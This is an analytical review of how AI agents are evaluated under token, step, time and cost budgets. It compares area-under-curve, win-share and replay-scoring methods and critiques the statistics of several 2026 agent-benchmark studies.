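Each of the three measures has a different winner. Agents A and B show how this can happen. With caps of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 steps, A's success rates are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and B's are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Each agent is best or tied at three of the five caps, so both have a win share of 60%. But B trails by 0.4 at each of the two caps where it loses, while A trails by 0.2 at each of its two, so the mean gap over all five caps is 0.16 for B and 0.08 for A.

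The best result at each budget is the same for every agent in the comparison, so an agent's mean gap is a constant minus its average success over the grid. The mean gap therefore ranks agents exactly as an area would if every tested budget had equal weight. The trapezoid rule can rank them differently on an uneven grid, such as BabyAI's 5, 7, 11, 16, 23 and 34 turns. Unlike an area, the mean gap also shows how much a user could gain on average by switching to the best agent at each budget, which is 2.92 points for Dual.

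The win share and the near-best share measure how often an agent is the best choice, or close to it, which the area does not show. A large lead at a few budgets can give an agent the largest area even if it is second-best at most other budgets. Someone who will choose one budget and keep to it may therefore want to know the shares as well.

But the win share depends heavily on which other agents are compared. Suppose an improved A, which solves one more task at every cap, joins the comparison. The original A drops from three wins to none and B from three to two, although neither has changed. Their mean gaps both rise by 0.06, so the difference between them stays the same.

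Training noise also limits what can be concluded from the table, because most of the results come from a single training run per reward and setting. In one setting, the researchers ran the training three times for each of two rewards. The Linear-Mag runs differed by around ten percentage points at intermediate budgets, and the Sigmoid-Gate runs differed by a few points. Sigmoid-Gate still generally did better than Linear-Mag at tight and intermediate budgets. The mean gaps of Dual, Gate and Sigmoid-Gate are within one point of each other, too close to rank.

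### What agents do with a larger budget

An agent can stay within its budget without using it to make decisions. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with tasks in which every action has a price. For example, a local search costs 18 units and a call to a deep-research tool costs 260. In 115 of the tasks, the agent can find the answer only through deep research, and reaching it costs about 322 units in total.

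The researchers gave GPT-5.4 stated budgets of 202, 370 and 644 units on these tasks. The first is too small for the necessary route, and the other two are large enough. The agent used deep research on none of the 115 tasks at the smallest budget, one at the middle and three at the largest. In most runs, it made no tool calls. It used few units because it stopped early, and a larger budget hardly changed that.

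On 72 other tasks, a search that used few units was enough. The researchers set budgets of 90, 240 and 480 units for these tasks, and all three models used more units as the budget grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro unnecessarily used deep research on one task at each of the two smaller budgets and on 14 at the largest. At the smallest budget, Gemini averaged 116 units and Claude Sonnet 122, both above the limit of 90.

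The researchers ran each task once per budget, so GPT-5.4's rise from zero to three tasks could be due to chance. Gemini's rise from one to 14 is nearly four standard errors, so it probably isn't due to chance. A success-versus-budget curve alone would show that GPT-5.4 gained little from a larger budget, but not that it had failed to buy the tool it needed. Gemini's unnecessary purchases wouldn't lower its curve if it still answered correctly within the budget.

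### Whether agents can predict what they still need

An agent has to know roughly how much work remains to pace itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first recorded runs without a budget limit. Then, for each turn, they showed the same model the run up to that point and asked it to estimate a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. They tested five models in four environments: box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repair and simulated warehouse management.

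In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated the budget they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Even in the best case, the actual amount fell inside the predicted range only about half the time. This could make a success-versus-budget curve drop steeply at small budgets. An agent that expects to need three more steps when it needs six will explore for too long and reach the cap before it finishes.

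The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task as possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping each run at the first prediction of failure would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, depending on the model. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The area under the curve doesn't count tokens saved on failed tasks, so this policy would only lower it.

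Lin and colleagues questioned the models about runs that had already ended, because making predictions during a run would itself use tokens. The results show how well the models can estimate how many more tokens a run will need, but not whether they would act on those estimates under a real limit.

Agents also have trouble with a budget that covers many tasks. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models a limited number of tool calls to share among a set of questions. The models frequently exceeded budgets they had been told about, and often used calls on questions where the tool helped little.

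Better allocation can help without extra calls. In one test, a model had to describe people, places and other entities accurately, with web searches on at most 40% of the questions. Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.74 out of 1 when its search requests were granted in order until the searches ran out. It scored 0.78 when a small classifier, trained on the model's internal activity, assigned the searches to the questions the model was least likely to answer well alone. With a shared budget, a call used on one question isn't available for the next, so success depends on the order of the questions. The area formula that treats each task's resource use separately then no longer applies.

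### Removing the stop but keeping the stated budget

Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, tested whether a cap had caused poor results. They repeated the runs it had stopped, this time without stopping them at the cap. The agents had to process millions of items, for instance by judging how well products match shoppers' searches. They had ten hours and 5 million tokens, far too few tokens for a large language model to read every item. Each agent therefore had to build a method that needed fewer tokens, such as a small specialised model, to produce the answers.

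The researchers told the agents that the harness would stop a run at the limit, and the agents could check their remaining budget at any time. The harness still stopped 21 of the 60 runs for using up their tokens, and in eight of those the agent had not delivered the required file of answers. The researchers compared each run's score with the same model's accuracy when it answered a sample of items one at a time. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent scored below the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy.

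The researchers then reran the 21 stopped cases from the start, still telling the agent its budget but no longer enforcing it. With these new results, 47 of the 60 runs were below the interval instead of 48. The cap therefore explains very little of the overall shortfall. At least 27 of the original 48 low scores came from runs that the cap had never stopped. In one of these, the agent read the first 49 lines of its input, concluded that there were no more, and declared the job finished with almost its whole budget left.

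But counting runs below a threshold hides some large improvements. On a task of detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 0.500 to 0.800 on the same task, and from 0.184 to 0.386 on a task of extracting product details. On the shopping-search task, GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached half the score it achieved when answering items one at a time.

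Even these gains may not be entirely due to removing the cap. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated only the runs that the cap had stopped, and many of those had gone badly. Some would probably have gone better the second time even with the cap, because an agent can choose an approach that uses less of its budget. Repeating the same 21 cases with the cap still enforced would show how much of the improvement comes from a second try. A more direct test would be to save each run when the cap takes effect and let the agent continue from there, so that its earlier choices stay the same.

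## Recorded runs scored at many cut-offs

Replay scoring produces a success-versus-budget curve from one set of long runs. The evaluator runs the agent on every task with a large cap, records how much budget each run had used when it first succeeded, and counts how many runs had succeeded by each smaller budget. In the earlier examples, six of Agent A's ten runs succeed under a cap of 50 steps, at steps 5, 5, 10, 10, 15 and 15. From these runs, the evaluator can calculate a success rate of 40% for a cap of 10 steps and 60% for a cap of 20 without running the agent again.

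Because the record covers every step, the evaluator doesn't have to guess the success rate between caps. Replay scoring also measures differences in success rate between caps much more precisely than separate runs do. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs succeed by step 30 and 63 by step 50. Both figures come from the same runs, so the gain is three late successes, with a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. With a separate set of 100 runs at each cap, the standard error would be about 7 points.

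To find when a run first succeeds, the evaluator has to check the work during the run without showing the agent the result, for instance by testing a copy of its files after each step. If the tests are slow, the evaluator can check every tenth step instead. If the agent then succeeds between two checks, the evaluator records the success as later than it was, or misses it if the agent undoes it before the next check.

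### First success or current state

Suppose an agent with a cap of 50 steps repairs a program at step 12, breaks it again at step 20 while tidying the code, repairs it once more at step 31, and declares the job finished at step 38. Three reasonable scoring rules give this run three different curves:

| Rule | Cut at 10 | Cut at 15 | Cut at 25 | Cut at 35 | Cut at 45 | Area up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
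| Credit from the first success | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Credit for the state at the cut-off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Credit once the agent declares it finished | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |

The curve can't fall under the first rule, because a later mistake can't cancel an earlier success. This rule suits a user whose own tests would stop the agent as soon as the program works. State scoring, which allows the curve to fall, suits a user who has to take whatever exists when the budget runs out. The third rule suits a user who can't check the work and relies on the agent to say when it is ready.

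### Would the agent have acted the same way?

Replay scoring assumes that the first 10 steps of a 50-step run are what the agent would have done with a cap of 10. The resulting curve shows the share of long runs that have succeeded by each step. Running the agent separately under each cap gives a second curve of success rates, and the two match, apart from noise, only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the limit it expects.

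This assumption can fail in either direction if the agent knows its budget. An agent that adapts well to a small budget, like those that Lamb and colleagues trained, would do better under a real cap than its long runs indicate, while one that makes careless mistakes when it hurries would do worse.

The harness can also break the assumption, even if the agent isn't told about the cap. Some harnesses, including the one for the question-answering agent GRA, require an answer when the tool calls run out. A 50-call run has no forced answer at call 10, so replay scoring at that cut-off would miss any successes that forcing one would have produced.

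An evaluator can test the assumption by running the agent again at one small cap and comparing the result with the replayed curve. With 100 runs in each set, the comparison would detect a difference of about 14 points. That is enough to notice an agent that changes its whole approach, but not one that only skips a few checks.

### The AI Security Institute's long runs

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study from June 2026, applies replay scoring on a large scale. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The main experiment tested six of them on five benchmarks, with three generations each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The researchers added results they had already collected in nearly the same way on two hacking benchmarks.

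| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Cap per run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 6 | 5 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 6 | 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 6 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 6 | 30 million |
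| Capture-the-flag hacking challenges | 71 | 10 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones (a simulated attack on a company network) | 1 | 5 | 100 million |

The caps cover everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. When the conversation exceeds 130,000 tokens, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, so a run can be far longer than what the model can read at once. On Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the models' only tool is the one for submitting an answer.

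A model may submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the harness prompts it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. In one condition, the harness reports only that it has saved the answer. In the other, it reports whether the answer was correct (or its score, on HealthBench), and the run ends after the first fully correct answer. Each model attempted each task five times in each condition, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs in the main experiment. The hacking benchmarks also had five runs per task, but only with feedback.

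The harness also ends a run early if the model submits three or more answers in a row that a second language model judges equivalent. Neither this rule nor the invitation to try again depends on the remaining budget, which makes it more plausible that a run with a smaller cap would have started the same way.

### Converting turns and hours into tokens

To find out how much the usual budgets miss, the researchers converted those budgets to tokens. Published evaluations on Terminal-Bench limit clock time, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task, and those on SWE-Bench Pro allow between 50 and 250 turns. For each recorded run, they looked up how many tokens the model had used when such a limit would have stopped it. They then averaged these counts for each model and took the median across models.

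On average, the time limits corresponded to 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and the turn limits to 0.5 to 16 million. Five times as many turns used about 34 times as many tokens, presumably because the model reprocesses the growing conversation at each turn. Individual runs differ from these averages, so a limit of 16 million tokens and a limit of 250 turns stop different runs. A run with long file listings reaches the token limit first, while one with many short commands reaches the turn limit first.

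For Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the published limits of up to 64,000 and 16,000 tokens apply only to what the model writes. The study applied the same limits to all tokens, which is stricter, so it may overstate how much those evaluations miss.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions. The last column shows each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets, because the researchers extended some budgets much further than others.

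| Benchmark | Usual budget | Extended budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The researchers conclude that raising budgets above their usual level gains little on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, however, the gain was only 1.3 points mostly because the usual budget was already close to the cap, which was just 37% higher. Over that range, success rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath, and by the study's own measure of growth at the cap, all six models were still improving.

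The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks, so each task accounts for 8.3 points. The 11.7-point gain means that 84 of the 720 runs first succeeded after a million tokens. The gain also varied between models, with a spread of about 11 points around the average.

On the capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at the cap. On The Last Ones, three of the five were still improving, while the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off. The researchers think Sonnet levelled off because it could get no further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off and the newer ones mostly kept improving. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

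How the runs ended helps explain these plateaus. The following figures are for runs with feedback:

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Out of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% |

A larger cap could have changed the outcome of only the runs in the last column. It could add at most 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 13 on Terminal-Bench. The plateau on SWE-Bench Pro is therefore firm under these rules, but it is partly a result of them, because nearly a third of the runs ended when the model kept submitting the same repair. Nobody knows how many of those runs would have produced a better repair had they continued.

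### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher curve because it solves new tasks, solves the same tasks in more of its runs, or needs fewer tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* separates these three effects. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes lucky one-off successes. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves a task within its reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs for such a task.

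The researchers estimated how each quantity changes with a model's release date. The table shows the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | +49 | +22 | 75% fewer |
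| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 19% fewer |

Reach and reliability together set the height of the curve at the cap. A model that can solve half the tasks, and solves those in 80% of its runs, has a success rate of about 40%. Using fewer tokens per task shifts the curve to the left. Of the factors in the product formula for the area, newer models have improved final success more consistently than earliness.

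A benchmark with a small fixed budget can therefore miss much of the progress between generations. On Terminal-Bench, FrontierMath and the capture-the-flag challenges, newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens after their first successes, so their lead tended to widen as the budget grew. Newer models may also start succeeding at smaller budgets. The correlation between release date and the budget at the first successes was negative on every benchmark, but most benchmarks had only six models, so a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

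### Repeated submissions and feedback

If the harness ended each run at the first submission, the curve would flatten wherever models tend to submit, however much budget was left. Letting them submit again turns the leftover tokens into further attempts. Between the first submission and the last, the share of runs with a success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. (For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if it scored above 0.38 out of 1.)

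Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also clearly helped on SWE-Bench Pro, but the differences on the other three benchmarks could be due to chance. Feedback can prompt a model to keep searching after a wrong answer. Without it, the model may repeat the same answer until the harness stops the run. On Terminal-Bench, models with feedback had made 90% of their improvement by the fifth submission, while models without it needed up to 14 submissions.

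These effects change how much a larger budget seems to help. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain beyond 64,000 tokens was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The pooled gain of 11.9 points applies neither to a user who can check answers nor to one who can't, so two separate curves are more useful.

Crediting any correct submission has a further problem when there is no feedback. If a run contains a dozen different answers to an exam question and one of them is right, the study counts the run as a success, but a user would have to know which answer to pick. The rule is fair for software with good tests, or for proofs that a computer can check. For an open question in medicine or history, it measures only whether the right answer appeared at some point, which is less than most users need. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among a run's submissions recovered much of the difference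 on some benchmarks.

The rule also rewards guessing, so the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. A model with hundreds of submissions could try every option.

Grading mistakes matter more when a single accepted submission makes the whole run a success. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers to Humanity's Last Exam. In a check against two stronger models, it accepted one wrong answer out of 2,186. At that rate, a run with ten wrong submissions has about a 0.5% chance of counting as a success, which is negligible.

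The same grader's errors are more worrying on HealthBench, where its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from those of the stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers argue that such errors cancel out on average because they go in both directions. But keeping the best score in each run favours upward errors. If the errors were independent, the best of three equally good answers would score about 0.2 too high on average. The errors cluster in particular conversations, which makes the effect smaller, but some of the 14-point improvement may still come from grader error.

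### One long run or ten short ones

Recorded runs can also show the effect of splitting a budget among several independent attempts. To score ten attempts that share 5 million tokens, the researchers cut each recorded run off at 500,000 tokens and counted a task as solved if any of the ten had succeeded by then.

| Benchmark, at its full cap | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs win from about |
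|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

So an agent's curve may be flat for a single long run even though the same tokens would bring more successes if the agent started over. With a small budget, one long run is better than ten short ones, because a tenth of the tokens isn't enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, even at the full cap.

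The comparison again assumes that the user can recognise a correct result, because someone who chooses blindly among ten answers may do no better than someone given only one.

### Scoring the state at each checkpoint

*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) scores the state of the work instead of the first success. It gave 11 configurations of image-reading language models five tasks in Blender, a program for building 3D scenes. The agents had to arrange furniture to match photographs (Layout), find where a picture was taken from (Camera), make an object's doors and drawers open and close (Articulated), build furniture from scratch (Reconstruction), and animate several moving objects (Dynamic). The benchmark scores each result from 0 to 100 by comparing it geometrically with the hidden original.

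The researchers then scored saved checkpoints of the runs as if the limit had been anywhere from 10 to 150 steps. From the smallest limit to the largest, the overall score (the average of the five tasks) rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the configuration, and the ranking of the configurations changed. The gains differed by up to 15.7 points, more than the 11.6-point gap between the first and last configurations in the main results (50.2 and 38.6).

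Some reordering would happen by chance, because the top three configurations in the main results are only 1.5 points apart and each configuration attempted each case once. But the unequal gains are large enough to also change the order among lower-ranked configurations.

Scores on the Camera task improved most, by 51.3 points on average. Since scores can't be negative, the average at 150 steps must be at least 51. In the main results, where the limit for this task was 30 steps, it was only 27, so the published ranking compares the agents when most were still far from finding the camera. Poor pacing probably explains little of this, because the task prompt doesn't mention a step limit.

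On Articulated, the change ranged from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 6.1. The scoring rule makes such falls likely. It penalizes an agent for the distance that a door should have moved but didn't, up to one metre, so an untouched cupboard with small doors already scores well. An agent that opens a drawer in the wrong direction can fall below its starting score. One configuration, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, moved only 13 of the 391 movable parts and still scored 59.6.

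The area under this curve would mostly measure the credit an agent gets without acting. When a task gives partial credit for its starting state, it makes sense to subtract the score of an agent that takes no action before computing the area.

Zhao and colleagues also found that configurations that used more of their step budget tended to have lower overall scores, with a rank correlation of −0.68. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.9 using 83% of its steps, while GPT-5.4 at medium effort scored 48.7 using 33%. This doesn't contradict the rising curves, because the correlation is across different agents, and a weaker agent may need more steps to get equally far. Testing whether more steps help a given agent requires following that agent through its own runs.

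### One budget for a whole series of tasks

Liang and colleagues apply first-success scoring to a series of tasks rather than a single task. Their robot-planning agents had to solve one or two training tasks and then a test task within a shared budget of 10,000 to 20,000 steps. The height of the curve at b steps is the share of series in which the agent solved every task using at most b steps in total. A series with a failed test never counts, so the curve ends at the final success rate. Each agent attempted five series per setting, so the curve rises in jumps of 20 percentage points.

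The product formula gives the area directly from these results. In the setting where the robot fills and heats jugs of water, the researchers' agent EMPIRIC solved all five series in an average of 1,331 steps. With an endpoint of 10,000 steps, its area is 1 − 0.133, or 0.87. A version without the built-in tool for estimating physical quantities also solved all five, in an average of 988 steps, for an area of 0.90.

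In the setting where balloons burst if they rise too high, EMPIRIC again solved all five series. The simpler version solved two, so the area under its curve can't exceed 0.4. A burst balloon can't be repaired, so a larger budget would not have helped.

The left part of these curves may not match how EMPIRIC would perform if it were given a small budget. EMPIRIC decides whether an experiment is worth the steps it takes, so with a budget of 1,000 steps instead of 10,000, it might experiment less and attempt the task sooner. The recorded runs don't show how well that would work.

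### The same runs measured in turns and in tool calls

If the record of each run counts several kinds of resource use, such as tokens and turns, the evaluator can redraw the curve in another unit without new runs. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* shows why that can matter. Its agents had to complete ten interdependent jobs within 24 turns, and some jobs had hidden conditions that an agent could discover only by attempting the job. To save tokens, the harness in some runs deleted all but the most recent fifth or tenth of the conversation.

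| Model and share of conversation kept | Jobs completed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all | 80% | 39 |
| GPT-5.5, one fifth | 85% | 82 |
| DeepSeek, all | 83% | 39.5 |
| DeepSeek, one fifth | 72% | 71.4 |
| DeepSeek, one tenth | 66% | 77.1 |

Deleting most of the conversation had little apparent effect on how many jobs GPT-5.5 completed, but the agent made twice as many tool calls. Nearly all the extra calls were to look up information again, and the agent fitted them into the same 24 turns by making more calls per turn. Restoring the deleted facts that DeepSeek could otherwise look up again cut its calls from 73 to 36.

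The study sets a tool budget of twice the number of calls in a reference solution but doesn't enforce it. Under an enforced cap, the two versions of GPT-5.5 would probably perform very differently. If the version with the shortened conversation completed its jobs at an even pace, it would have finished about 40% of them by call 39, when the other version had finished 80%. The even pace is a guess, and a record of when each job was completed would show the actual pace. An agent that knew its calls were limited might also look things up less often.

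The drop from 83% to 66% may partly reflect the cap of 24 turns. DeepSeek averaged between 22.8 and 23.6 turns in these runs, so many of them must have reached the cap. If the harness logged turns, tool calls and tokens at each completed job in longer runs, the same set of runs would yield a curve for each of the three.

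## Studies that report an area for agents

Few studies of AI agents report an area under a success-versus-budget curve. In those that do, the agent with the higher final score usually also has the larger area. The measure is more common in two older fields, where the budget is used for learning.

In active learning, a program chooses which examples a person should label, and a classifier learns from them. *Multiple-criteria Based Active Learning with Fixed-size Determinantal Point Processes* (Zhan, Li and Chan, 2021) plots accuracy against the number of labels and ranks methods by the area under the curve. The authors warn that the areas are sometimes very close, because all methods start and end at the same points and most converge after half the budget. On one set of medical data, all seven methods have areas between 0.953 and 0.970.

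In reinforcement learning, the budget is the number of training steps. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the success-rate curve for robot controllers over the whole training budget, and the success rate at one chosen number of steps.

In both fields, the system changes as it uses the budget, while an agent's budget limits a single attempt by an unchanged model. A system can therefore score well on one kind of area and poorly on the other. For example, a robot controller might need little training but still take 200 movements to pick up a cube.

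### AgentBalance: one curve from many settings

*AgentBalance* presents a method for building teams of language-model agents. For each question, the method selects the models and sets which agents exchange messages. The study compares it with four other methods on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), HumanEval (short programming problems) and MATH (mathematics problems). The budgets are the total price of the tokens for a test and the average waiting time per question.

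The AgentBalance study runs each method in several settings, without cutting any run short. Each setting gives one point with an average cost and a success rate. Three of the rival methods use a single language model throughout, so their settings are the candidate models. For AgentBalance, the settings are four combinations of parameters that favour cheaper or stronger teams.

The researchers then draw the upper envelope of each method's points, which is the shape of a string stretched over the top of them. Between two neighbouring points on the envelope, with costs b₁ and b₂ and success rates p₁ and p₂, the performance at budget B is

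P(B) = p₁ + (p₂ − p₁) × (B − b₁)/(b₂ − b₁)

If one setting costs $0.10 and solves 70% of the questions, and another costs $0.30 and solves 80%, the performance at $0.20 is 75%. A user could achieve this average by sending half the questions to each setting.

To compute the area, the researchers start every envelope at zero cost and zero success. They end it at the largest budget of the unmodified multi-agent system that the methods build on, and add that system's result to every envelope as a shared last point. They compute separate areas for token cost and waiting time. They don't divide the areas by the width of the budget range, so the areas can exceed 1.

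| Test | Token cost: AgentBalance | Token cost: best rival | Waiting time: AgentBalance | Waiting time: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.297 | 1.269 | 250.0 | 243.2 |
| HumanEval | 1.880 | 1.885 | 476.5 | 474.9 |
| MATH | 3.523 | 3.515 | 602.4 | 592.9 |

AgentBalance has the largest area in five of the six comparisons. The exception is token cost on HumanEval, where G-Designer's area is slightly larger. Of the four budgets that the study tabulates for that comparison, AgentBalance has the higher success rate at $0.03, $0.04 and $0.12, by 1.0, 1.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and trails by 0.06 points at $0.60. But success can't exceed 100%, so an area of 1.885 requires a budget range of at least $1.885, and more than two thirds of that range lies above $0.60, the highest tabulated budget.

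The reversal is too small to matter. Over a range of about $2, a difference of 0.005 in area is an average difference of 0.25 percentage points in success rate, which is less than the 0.6 points that one of HumanEval's 164 problems contributes.

The area is a useful check on the results at the four tabulated budgets, because it covers the whole range and doesn't depend on which budgets were chosen. Those four seem to favour AgentBalance. On every test, its four success rates under the token budgets are identical to its four under the time budgets, so the budgets are probably the tokens and time that its own four settings used. If so, AgentBalance is compared at points where its results were measured, while the other methods' results there are mostly interpolated.

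Starting the curve at zero also produces some odd figures. On MMLU, a rival method called MasRouter scores 15.18% at $0.07, 28.19% at $0.13 and 69.36% at $0.32. These points lie on a straight line through zero, so they are almost certainly interpolated between zero and the cheapest setting tested, which would cost at least $0.32. MMLU questions have four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25% for free. MasRouter's 15% therefore shows only that the researchers didn't test it at a cheap setting.

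### What the envelope hides

The envelope assumes that a user can pick the best setting for each budget, but the researchers pick those settings from the test results, so some will have been chosen partly by luck. If two settings cost the same and both truly solve 80% of questions, the better result on 100 questions will average about 82%. The single-model baselines were selected from at least eleven candidate models and AgentBalance from four settings, so this bias probably favours the baselines. As with choosing the best cap, measuring the chosen settings on fresh questions corrects the bias.

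The envelope also leaves out how cost varies between questions. A setting that averages one cent per question might cost a tenth of a cent on most questions and ten cents on a few. A company that pays one monthly bill can accept that, but a hard cap of one cent per question would stop the expensive runs, and the envelope doesn't show how many of them would fail.

The area is a poor measure of robustness to limits because the left part of the curve comes from small, cheap models and the right part from large ones. The curve shows how good a system one can buy at each price, not how one agent performs when it has to stop early.

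### BeliefWeaver: areas over steps and time

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, come closer to measuring an area for individual attempts. When an agent is stuck on a long task, their system, BeliefWeaver, lists possible causes of the failure, checks them with quick diagnostic commands, and chooses which repair the agent should try next. If the repair doesn't improve the result, BeliefWeaver restores the files to their earlier state but keeps the evidence from the failed attempt.

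The researchers tested it on 113 command-line tasks: 65 from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 23 from Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 25 from Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench. Each task had a total time limit of between 10 and 30 minutes. An agent first worked until it stopped or had used half of that time. Every method then continued from the same saved state with the same remaining time. The baseline was the original agent, Terminus-2, continuing without help.

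Starting from a shared state removes the noise caused by different beginnings. But the areas then cover only the second part of each attempt, and the agent may already have earned much of its score when the measurement starts.

The continuation consists of rounds, and the researchers score the result after each one. Let nₖ be the number of steps in round k and qₖ the score after it, with q₀ as the starting score. If the agent takes N steps in total and ends with the score q_end, its area over steps is

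Step-AUC = (Σ nₖ × qₖ₋₁ + (H − N) × q_end) / H

During a round, the agent keeps the score of the previous round. After its last step, it keeps its final score up to the horizon H. The area over time works the same way, with t₀ as the start of the continuation and T as the end of the time budget:

Time-AUC = 1/(T − t₀) × ∫ q(t) dt, from t₀ to T

Both run from 0 to 1, and the study multiplies them by 100.

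The time budget is fixed in advance, but H is the number of steps in the longest continuation among all the methods compared on that task. Adding a method can therefore change every other method's area. Suppose that method X completes a task in one round of 12 steps. Method Y reaches a score of 0.6 after 4 steps and then spends 16 more without improving. The longest run has 20 steps, so Y is ahead. If a third method joins and wanders for 40 steps, X is ahead:

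| Method | Step-AUC, H = 20 | Step-AUC, H = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| X | (12 × 0 + 8 × 1)/20 = 0.40 | (12 × 0 + 28 × 1)/40 = 0.70 |
| Y | (4 × 0 + 16 × 0.6)/20 = 0.48 | (4 × 0 + 36 × 0.6)/40 = 0.54 |

The third method doesn't have to solve anything to cause this. A step limit chosen beforehand would avoid the problem.

### Results for BeliefWeaver and its students

The researchers also trained a smaller model, the student, to take over several of the judgements that a large model makes in BeliefWeaver. One version learned only from the large model's answers. Another also learned from the large model's answers to situations that the student had itself brought about. The table gives averages over all 113 tasks, with the half-widths of the 95% intervals:

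| Method | Final score | Step-AUC | Time-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.6 ± 6.7 | 26.7 ± 7.3 | 46.8 ± 7.0 |
| BeliefWeaver | 53.7 ± 6.6 | 29.5 ± 7.4 | 48.4 ± 6.9 |
| Student, answers only | 55.6 ± 7.2 | 29.9 ± 8.2 | 50.3 ± 7.3 |
| Student, further training | 58.4 ± 6.6 | 29.2 ± 7.6 | 50.1 ± 7.2 |

BeliefWeaver beats the baseline on all three measures. The intervals overlap widely, but in a paired comparison the gains in final score and Step-AUC are statistically significant.

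Wu and colleagues take the larger areas as a sign that BeliefWeaver makes progress earlier, but the areas don't establish this, because solving more tasks also increases them. BeliefWeaver's Time-AUC was 1.6 points higher than the baseline's, and its final score was 5.1 points higher. Time-AUC would rise by the same 1.6 points if BeliefWeaver earned the baseline's points at the same times as the baseline did and earned the extra 5.1 points with an average of 31% of the time budget left.

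Of the two students, the one with further training has the higher final score, by 2.8 points, but the other has a slightly larger area over both steps and time. The results don't support either ranking with any confidence, because the Step-AUC difference is only 0.7 points and each student's interval extends about 8 points either way. If the differences are real, the further training helps the agent finish more of its work but makes it a little slower.

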